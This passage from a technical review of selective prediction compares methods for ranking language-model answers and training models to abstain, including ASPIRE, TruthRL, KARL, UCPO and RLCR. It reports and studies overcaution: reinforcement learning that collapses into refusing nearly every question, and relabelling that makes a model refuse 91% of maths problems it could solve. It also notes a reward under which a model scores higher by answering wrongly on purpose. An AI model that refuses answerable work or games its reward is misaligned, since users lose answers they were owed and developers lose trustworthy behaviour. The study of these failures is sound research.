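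A few answers ranked favorably by chance can't explain the gains in AUACC. Among CoQA's 7,983 test answers, a wrong answer ranked first lowers AUACC by only 0.12 points, while ASPIRE raises it by 1.40. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so chance in training may also have contributed, especially to the smallest differences.

AUACC is far lower on TriviaQA than on CoQA, even though AUROC is higher, because the model gets fewer questions right. ASPIRE closed 21% of the gap between semantic entropy and a perfect ranking on CoQA, 13% on TriviaQA and 29% on SQuAD.

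Chen and Yoon (2024), in *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs*, report a much larger improvement on CoQA, from an AUROC of 51.3% to 80.3%. The lower figure matches the AUROC of P(True) on OPT-30B, a larger, untuned model whose answers differed from the tuned model's. When both methods score the same tuned model, ASPIRE's AUROC is 5.6 points higher than semantic entropy's.

### How much comes from learning to judge

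ASPIRE's answering prompt improves the system's answers, and its judging prompt improves their ranking. One can separate the two effects by computing semantic entropy with and without the answering prompt.

| Model and dataset | AUACC of untuned model with semantic entropy | Gain from answering prompt | Further gain from judging | AUACC of ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, CoQA | 76.31 | 14.92 | 1.40 | 92.63 |
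| OPT-2.7B, TriviaQA | 40.72 | 12.86 | 1.48 | 55.06 |
| OPT-2.7B, SQuAD | 51.53 | 41.68 | 1.52 | 94.73 |
| GPT2-XL, CoQA | 63.03 | 21.37 | 1.25 | 85.65 |
| GPT2-XL, TriviaQA | 24.37 | 12.31 | 1.38 | 38.06 |
| GPT2-XL, SQuAD | 10.38 | 78.24 | 1.24 | 89.86 |

For OPT-2.7B, self-evaluation accounts for only 4% to 10% of the total gain in AUACC. Tuning the model to answer and then using semantic entropy would give most of the benefit, but would require generating ten extra answers per question. Even likelihood, which takes almost no extra computation, reaches an AUACC of 90.80 on CoQA with the tuned model.

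Self-evaluation accounts for a much larger share of the improvement when measured by AUROC. On CoQA, the answering prompt raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 70.96 to 74.61, and ASPIRE raised it further to 80.25. Learning to judge answers therefore accounted for 61% of the total improvement on CoQA, compared with 45% on TriviaQA and 43% on SQuAD. Most of what users gain comes from better answers, but a good part of the improvement in separating correct answers from wrong ones comes from self-evaluation.

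The gains on SQuAD probably come as much from learning the answer format as from better understanding. GPT2-XL answers 7% of the questions correctly without tuning, even though its input includes the passage, and 75% with the answering prompt. SQuAD's reference answers are short spans copied from the passage, and an answer that adds much to them counts as wrong. An answering prompt can therefore raise accuracy by teaching the model to stop after the right span, even if the model understands the passage no better.

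Chen and colleagues also compare their tuned OPT-2.7B with the untuned OPT-30B. The smaller model was more accurate on CoQA and SQuAD. On TriviaQA it was less accurate (29% against 39%), but its AUACC was 55.06, compared with 36.92 for OPT-30B when asked to evaluate its own answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small model with ASPIRE can be better at selective prediction than a much larger one.

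That conclusion is limited by OPT-30B's self-evaluation score, which had an AUROC of 48.90 on TriviaQA, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues report no likelihood or entropy scores for this model. If semantic entropy worked as well on OPT-30B as on the untuned OPT-2.7B, where it closed 59% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking, OPT-30B's AUACC on TriviaQA would be about 61. This rough estimate suggests that the larger model did worse because its self-evaluation score ranked its answers poorly.

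### What the settings change

The score uses only likelihood when α = 0 and only self-evaluation when α = 1. The table gives AUROC for the tuned OPT-2.7B.

| α | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.23 | 81.74 | 75.72 |
| 0.25 | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |
| 0.5 | 80.18 | 84.33 | 82.16 |
| 0.75 | 78.37 | 81.52 | 80.98 |
| 1 | 76.08 | 76.39 | 79.48 |

Combining likelihood with self-evaluation beats using either alone on all three datasets, so the two must catch partly different errors. Self-evaluation alone is better than likelihood on CoQA and SQuAD, where the model can check its answer against a passage, but worse on TriviaQA. With GPT2-XL, however, self-evaluation alone is worse than likelihood on all three datasets, so having a passage may not explain the difference.

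Chen and colleagues chose α = 0.25 using separate TriviaQA questions and OPT-2.7B, then kept it for every model and dataset. It gives the best AUACC throughout. On TriviaQA, however, α = 0.5 gave a higher AUROC for four of the six models, by almost 2 points for the smallest OPT model. Because 0.25 and 0.5 give such similar results for OPT-2.7B, a developer doesn't need to search finely, but should try both values on their own questions.

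The wrong answers in the training data also matter, and a judge learns most from varied mistakes that the model is likely to make. When the developers drew the ten candidates at random instead of by beam search, the result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. On CoQA, a temperature of 1 gave an AUROC of 79.86, close to the beam search result. A temperature of 0.1 mostly repeated the same answer and gave 77.96. A temperature of 2 produced odd answers that the model would rarely give in use, and gave 77.91.

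ASPIRE needs a lot of training data to reach its best results. The next table gives its figures for OPT-2.7B by training set size.

| Method and training questions | CoQA AUACC | CoQA AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC | SQuAD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, untuned model | 76.31 | 70.96 | 78.06 | 68.40 |
| ASPIRE, 1,000 | 80.87 | 67.01 | 78.98 | 71.42 |
| ASPIRE, 2,000 | 85.71 | 73.72 | 79.24 | 75.74 |
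| ASPIRE, 5,000 | 87.83 | 74.58 | 82.06 | 77.09 |
| ASPIRE, 10,000 | 90.46 | 78.29 | 83.13 | 79.46 |
| ASPIRE, 50,000 | 92.63 | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |

With 1,000 training questions, ASPIRE's AUROC on CoQA is 4 points lower than semantic entropy's on the untuned model. Its AUACC is still higher because its answers are better. All runs had 50,000 training steps of eight examples each, so runs on the smallest training set repeated it hundreds of times. The prompts may have partly memorised it, and shorter training might work better.

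ASPIRE trains both prompts on the same questions, and the table compares the result with an untuned model. A developer with 1,000 questions therefore can't tell from the table whether to add a judging prompt or just tune the answers and rely on likelihood to judge them.

### Limits of the evidence

Chen and colleagues tuned models of up to 2.7 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. They expect similar improvements in larger models, but their results are mixed. For the OPT family, ASPIRE's lead over semantic entropy on CoQA grew with model size, from 2.2 points of AUROC at 350 million parameters to 5.2 at 1.3 billion and 5.6 at 2.7 billion. For GPT-2, the lead on CoQA was 3.8, 4.4 and 3.2 points from the smallest of three models to the largest, and the lead on SQuAD shrank with each increase in size.

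Every test was also in-domain. For example, the prompts tuned on CoQA were tested only on CoQA questions. The experiments therefore don't show how well a judging prompt works on the unforeseen questions that a deployed system gets.

The grading also rejects some right answers. The tests count an answer as right only if its Rouge-L is above 0.7. To check this cut-off, Chen and colleagues hand-graded 200 answers per dataset, all of which partly matched the reference. Of the answers the cut-off had counted as wrong, 6% on CoQA, 13% on TriviaQA and 24% on SQuAD were right.

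Such mistakes can make the method look better than it is, as one of the paper's examples shows. A TriviaQA question asks for a director of the CIA in the 1970s. The reference answer is "George Bush", and the model answered "George H W Bush". Two of the four words match, so the Rouge-L is 0.67 and the answer counts as wrong. ASPIRE gave it a score of −1.04, lower than any of the four correct answers in the same list. Chen and colleagues present the low score as a success, but it was a mistake because the answer names the right man.

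This may be because the labels for training the judging prompt also came from Rouge-L, with an even stricter cut-off, so the judge may have learned to give low scores to correct answers with extra words. ASPIRE's lead barely changes when the tests use a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.9, but those tests still use Rouge-L to measure word overlap.

### LoRA and a small graded set

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, address several of these limits. They worked with LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B, graded the answers with a language model, and tested on subjects and formats missing from the training data.

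They left the answers unchanged and trained only the judgement, using LoRA. LoRA changes the processing inside a network, whereas a soft prompt changes only the input. Where a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + UV instead. If W is d × d, then U is d × r and V is r × d. Training changes only U and V. With r = 8 and d = 4,096, the width of LLaMA-2 7B, U and V together have 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W.

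Unlike ASPIRE's judging prompt, a LoRA adapter would change the answers if it were active while the model generated them, so the system has to switch it off for answering and on for judging. The system also can't reuse the states stored during answering, because the adapted network would have computed different ones. It has to process the question and answer again, but this takes only a single pass.

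Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. To keep the adapter from distorting the model too much, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Averaged over six models, the penalty raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, but it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points.

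A probe on the frozen model's last layer beat the untrained scores on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, good results required both LoRA and a written question about whether the answer was right. Training on about 1,000 graded examples worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and further examples helped less after about 5,000. ASPIRE needed far more examples on CoQA, but it also had to use them to teach a much smaller model to answer.

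Such a judge could be learning only which topics the model tends to get wrong, without considering the answer. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in the training data with incorrect ones while keeping the original labels, so that only the question carried information about the label. The resulting judge did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained on the real answers. A normally trained judge therefore relies partly on recognising hard questions and partly on assessing the answer.

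The judgement transferred fairly well. It worked about equally well across broad subject areas, although the training data had almost no social science. A judge trained on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on that open-ended format. When a question was unanswerable, the judges also gave the answer lower confidence than untrained scores did.

They also ranked solutions to programming problems better, although the training data contained no programming. AUROC rose from 66.2% to 85.1% for Mistral 7B and from 56.9% to 80.0% for LLaMA-2 7B. However, these figures come from only 62 problems, and LLaMA-2 solved just two of them, so its AUROC depends entirely on where those two correct solutions ranked. Calibration got slightly worse for two of the three models tested.

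### A judge for other models' answers

Kapoor and colleagues also found that a judge based on Mistral 7B assessed LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than one based on LLaMA-2 7B did. This casts doubt on the idea that a model has information about its own reliability that other models lack.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on larger models by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions. Qwen was better at judging both, probably because it knows more of the right answers. When the judges saw only the question and had to predict whether a given model would get it right, they did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. "Self-evaluation" may therefore be a misleading name for what tuning teaches, since the judge has to know the subject and the usual signs of error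 but need not be the model that answered.

So one judge could assess answers from many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with judges trained on a single model's answers and with untrained P(True). The answers were free-form and averaged 198 tokens, much longer than ASPIRE's. Each row of the table gives AUROC on about 3,500 test questions.

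| Answers to judge | P(True), no training | Judge trained on this model's answers | Judge trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B, MMLU | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | not given | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU (not among the eight) | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU (not among the eight) | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

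The shared judge was at least as good as the specialised one in every row, even for models whose answers it had never seen. It was trained on more data, the answers of all eight models, but a developer with several models can have the same advantage.

The shared judge also ranked Llama3-70B's answers much better than that model's own P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584. At a selective risk of 5%, the judge allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a specialised judge. Someone using a commercial model without access to its weights could therefore train a small open model to check the commercial model's answers.

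Moving to a new dataset was harder than moving to a new model. On TriviaQA, the shared judge trained only on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, against 0.895 for a specialised judge trained on TriviaQA and 0.839 for P(True). The shared judge therefore ranked answers as well as the specialised one, but its probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3. Xiao and colleagues reduced this error to 3.1 points by readjusting the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data. A judge trained on one dataset may be ready to rank answers on another, but setting its threshold requires graded answers to the new kind of question.

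### When an untrained score is good enough

The value of tuning depends on how well the model judges without it. Asking OPT-2.7B to judge its own CoQA answers was almost useless, so ASPIRE had a lot of room to improve on it. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) already had an AUROC of 0.861, and a trained judge added less than 0.02. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, since Llama3-70B is larger than Qwen3-32B but its P(True) was poor.

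The type of question also matters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a model's untrained verdict on its own answer with average likelihood. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the verdict's AUROC was higher by about 0.21 for Phi-2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by as much as 0.33 for a 7-billion-parameter one. On TruthfulQA, the differences were much smaller and varied with the prompt, and likelihood often had the higher AUROC.

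Methods that require no training are also improving. *Circe* (2026) combines a model's output confidence with signals from its internal computation. Averaged over five models, its AUROC was 3.1% to 7.4% higher than the best competing score in each of four areas, including mathematics and knowledge questions. It ranked first in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and area.

LoRA or a judging prompt is worth trying only if a comparison of the untrained scores on a few hundred graded answers shows that they give high confidence to too many wrong answers.

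## Training the model itself to say "I don't know"

Selection scores are compared with a threshold outside the model to determine when to abstain. A developer can instead train the answering model to write "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, so the system needs no separate score. But the labels or rewards used in training determine how cautious the model becomes, and changing that later usually requires retraining.

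### Relabelling the questions a model misses

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once, compared its answers with the reference answers, and then fine-tuned it on all the questions. In the main version, each training example contains the reference answer, a question asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. If the model had answered "Vitamin C" to the vitamin question, the example would give "Vitamin K" as the answer and "I am unsure" as the reply. Another version replaces the reference answer to a missed question with an expression of uncertainty, which teaches the model to abstain outright.

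The main version of R-Tuning still answers every question, so one can rank its answers by a weighted combination of the probability of "sure" and the probability of the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the ranking by average precision, which averages selective accuracy over the points in the ranking where a correct answer appears. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers, using three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. R-Tuning did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the gains were uneven. On MMLU subjects seen in training, it raised average precision from 51.9% to 68.9% for LLaMA-13B but only from 58.2% to 59.1% for LLaMA-7B.

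A single attempt is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the model may guess correctly or make a mistake on a question it can answer. Zhang and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions whose answers had the highest entropy as unsure. This method doesn't require grading the answers, and it gave a higher average precision in 8 of 12 comparisons.

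The labels also become outdated, because they describe the model before fine-tuning, which changes what the model can answer. In R-Tuning's main version, the training example supplies the missing fact, so the model may learn that the answer is vitamin K while also learning to be unsure of it. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%. Labels made from single attempts before that training would be wrong for many questions after it.

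Relabelling can also teach a general habit of refusing. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reply "I don't know" to factual questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts. They call this baseline R-Tuning, though it replaces the answers instead of adding a statement of certainty. When they gave the model school mathematics problems from GSM8K, it abstained on 91.3%, and its accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 83.0% before this training.

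### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues propose TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. The model samples several responses to each training question, and a grader gives each one a reward of +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is an abstention. Training then makes the responses with higher rewards more probable. Because the rewards depend on the model's current answers, they change as its knowledge changes.

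These rewards imply a threshold. Suppose abstaining earns r, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

so the model should answer when 2p − 1 > r, which means p > (1 + r)/2. This is the earlier cost rule with L = (1 + r)/(1 − r). TruthRL's reward of 0 gives a threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues also trained models with r = −0.5 and r = 0.5. The table shows the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the model's input.

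| Abstention reward r | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The models' behavior roughly matches the derivation. When r rose from 0 to 0.5, the model stopped answering another 9.7% of all questions. Judging by the change in the totals, 63% of those answers would have been right, as expected if the model dropped answers whose probability of being correct was between 0.50 and 0.75.

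Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward works best, but their test score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which, like the neutral reward, gives abstentions 0 points. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with r = 0.5 would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The choice of reward therefore depends on how harmful errors are when the model is used.

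### One group of answers under two rewards

TruthRL trains with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. This method compares each response only with the other responses to the same question. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model samples eight responses to the vitamin question. Two are right, two are abstentions and four are wrong. A binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The ternary reward gives abstentions 0 instead of −1, which raises the mean to −0.25 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.83.

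| Response | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The binary reward discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. The ternary reward encourages abstaining here because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, an abstention's reward of 0 would be below the group mean, so its advantage would be negative.

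Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two contain questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows the average across the four test sets for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows abstention | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
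| Relabelling with "I don't know" | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

TruthRL produced 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers than the binary reward, but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. Without retrieved documents, it cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. It also did not make the model refuse questions in general. On GSM8K, the model abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%.

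Wei and colleagues added their fixed labels to the ternary reward, so that abstaining earned +1 on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the average score (right minus wrong) from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model's knowledge changed.

### How training collapses into refusing everything

Gao and colleagues found that the same ternary reward can make a model abstain on nearly every question. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell. They traced this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common type of group from which the model learned anything about abstaining.

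In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage however few abstentions there are. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. This update is appropriate for a question the model can't answer, but the same parameters control its behaviour on every question, so the model also becomes more likely to abstain on questions it could answer. Right answers then appear in fewer samples, and more groups contain none. When all eight responses are abstentions, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal.

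The collapse is sometimes only partial. In Gao and colleagues' final comparison, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the ternary reward abstained on 53.6% of Natural Questions, and Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.0%. Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain mathematically why a model may stay collapsed. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model, known as the KL penalty, and many developers expect it to prevent extreme changes. Let σ be the model's probability of answering, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ the log-odds before training, q the probability that the answer is right, λ the penalty for a wrong answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty. The two forces on v are

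- from the reward: σ(1 − σ) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]
- from the KL penalty: −σ(1 − σ) × β(v − v₀).

The reward for answering well and the pull back towards the original model both contain the factor σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.09 when the model answers 90% of the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time, so both terms shrink as the model stops answering.

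Che and colleagues show that collapse in their model requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model chooses during training, and that choice must depend on a limited internal signal shared across questions. If the model could set its probability of answering separately for each question, it would learn nearly the right threshold.

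In one simulation, the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4.5. Answering everything earns an average of −1.48 points per question, and abstaining on everything earns 0. Answering only the easier half would earn 0.23, if the model could tell the halves apart perfectly. With a strong but imperfect signal of which half a question belonged to, the best policy answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained model answered none. Its average reward rose from a negative value towards 0 throughout training, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

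GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another problem when answers are rare. If a group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions, the size of the penalty λ cancels out, and the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Training therefore pushes the model to answer whenever q is above 0.5, even though the threshold should be 0.82 when λ = 4.5.

To test the theory on language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points, and used a training algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000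 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast but recovered on most questions after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues ran it only once. Their theory predicts that recovery is possible but very slow, and few developers would keep training that long.

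Che and colleagues argue that TruthRL's success does not contradict these results, because it uses λ = 1, for which the cancelled penalty makes no difference, and because retrieved documents may make answering gain points on average. Wei and colleagues' figures partly support this. With retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model gave slightly more right than wrong answers on CRAG. Without them, it got 44.5% wrong and 40.1% right, yet it still answered 55% of the questions after TruthRL training. If the training questions were similar, answering lost points on average without causing collapse, which fits the theory only if one of the other conditions failed.

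### Three repairs

KARL samples a group of responses to each question and sets the reward according to whether any of them is right. If so, right answers get +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If not, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. KARL thus estimates which questions the model can answer from its current responses, so the estimate stays up to date during training. To avoid early collapse, KARL first trains on part of the data with a binary reward, under which groups without right answers have no effect. It then switches to the new reward for all questions.

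*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but adjusts the advantage of abstentions afterwards. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues first tried changing the reward itself, but this also shifted the group's mean and weakened the signal from rare right answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with TruthRL.

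Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, compare right and wrong answers only with each other, then set the advantage of an abstention to γ times the advantage of a right answer. With R, W and U as the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions,

γ = W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U.

The first term encourages abstaining when errors are common, and the second discourages it when abstentions are common and the model is often right. UCPO discards any group without at least one right and one wrong answer.

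Applying the formulas to groups of eight shows how differently the repairs treat an abstention. The comparison uses the basic form of UCPO, without the smoothing that Zeng and colleagues add for small groups.

| Right / abstained / wrong | TruthRL | KARL's new reward | TIAR | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 / 4 | +0.30 | −0.58 | +0.63 | +0.59 |
| 0 / 2 / 6 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.73 | discarded |
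| 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | discarded |

KARL and UCPO discourage abstention when abstentions are common but some responses are still correct. TIAR does not, and it strengthens the incentive to abstain in the groups that Gao and colleagues say cause the collapse. None of the three provides a training signal on a question when every response is an abstention, so they have to prevent collapse before it is complete.

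KARL increased the number of answers. The table compares it with the ternary reward on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Natural Questions. The last column gives an estimate, based on the difference in totals, of how many of KARL's additional answers were correct.

| Test set | Ternary: right / wrong | KARL: right / wrong | Share of additional answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% | 60% |
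| TriviaQA | 61.4% / 6.3% | 67.9% / 8.6% | 74% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% | 77% |

The additional answers are worth having if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but not on Natural Questions if it loses twice as many. KARL's selective accuracy is also lower on all three sets, for instance 72% against 75% on Natural Questions. This is partly because its reward penalises an abstention if any of the other responses is right. If seven other responses all attempt an answer, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering only when p is below about 0.2. KARL therefore sets a lower threshold for answering than TruthRL as well as guarding against collapse, and the results do not separate the effects of the two.

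The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which mainly contains questions that a model should decline to answer. TIAR had a higher F1 for abstention than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, TIAR would win at least 17 of them 36% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run of only 20 steps. Pan and colleagues criticise TruthRL's fixed threshold of 0.5, but their correction is positive when p̂ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so it doesn't move the threshold.

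In their tests of UCPO, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0.5 or more, the model collapsed, with abstentions rising to 100% during training. The model trained with UCPO abstained on only 39% of the test problems, and its selective accuracy was 28.5%, up from 19.1% without training. Removing UCPO's changing factor γ raised abstentions to 80%.

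But more than 70% of the answers UCPO returned were still wrong. Under TruthRL's scoring, the UCPO model would get about −26 points per 100 problems, while a model that always abstained would get 0. The collapsed model was close to the best policy for those rewards because the original model could solve so few problems. UCPO helps a developer who wants the model to keep attempting hard problems, but it does this by no longer penalizing errors as the fixed reward did.

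Che and colleagues doubt that adjustments to sampling can solve the problem. They prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and drawing new ones leaves the expected change per sampled response the same, since the discarded groups had no effect. This proof does not rule out UCPO, which also discards groups that do have an effect, or KARL, which changes the reward. They tested neither method. Their experiments made the model choose between answering and refusing in a single token, and they have not shown that refusals written in free text collapse in the same way.

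KARL and UCPO reduce over-abstention in short tests with small models, but nobody has shown that they prevent it on the kind of training mix that Che and colleagues used. The published results for both methods also compare models that answer different shares of the questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) retrained R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO to compare them under a shared set-up.

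### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold to that confidence only when the system is in use. Training then cannot make the model stop answering, and the developer can change the penalty for an error without retraining.

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, works this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced it. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1, the reward is

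y − (s − y)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.49 if the model states 0.7, 0.40 if it states 1.0, and 0.45 if it states 0.5, so stating the true probability gives the highest reward. If the model does this, its average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. This increases with p, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

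*Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that some penalties for inaccurate probabilities do not preserve this second incentive. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.6, gets 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

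Che and colleagues see a milder version of this problem in RLCR. Since p² is almost flat near 0, raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, which gives little incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. They therefore give correctness more weight than the Brier term. With a weight of 2, the same improvement adds 0.11.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the mix of questions that had made it stop answering. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, again in a single run. The confidence came from a small probe on the model's internal state, so the result may not carry over to confidence the model states in words. Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks the model's commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

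### Rewarding the ranking directly

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* proposes RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), which trains the model to lower AURC, the average selective risk over all coverage levels. The paper argues that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, since a calibrated score may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a badly calibrated score may still rank every right answer above every wrong one.

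Both claims are true, but they count less against RLCR than the paper suggests. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of ten answers, six of them right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier penalty of 0.24. Giving the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0 lowers the penalty to 0. RLCR therefore also rewards separation, though part of its reward depends on calibration.

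AURC depends on the order of a whole set of answers, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each one. RLSR uses the weight that AURC gives to an error at rank t among n answers, leaving out the division by n:

w = 1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n.

RLSR gives +w for a right answer and −w for a wrong one, whereas AURC itself would only penalise wrong answers. Among ten answers, w is 2.93 for the most confident, 0.65 for the sixth most confident and 0.10 for the least confident. The model therefore gains most by being confident when it is right, and loses little from a wrong answer given with low confidence.

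Ranking the whole training set after every step would take too long, so RLSR ranks only the current batch. It samples 32 responses to each of 48 questions and ranks all 1,536 together. It then subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward, as in GRPO, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The paper compares RLSR with RLCR and with reinforcement learning that rewards only accuracy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on a modified version of HotpotQA. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column covers six datasets unlike the training data.

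| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AURC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
| Accuracy only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

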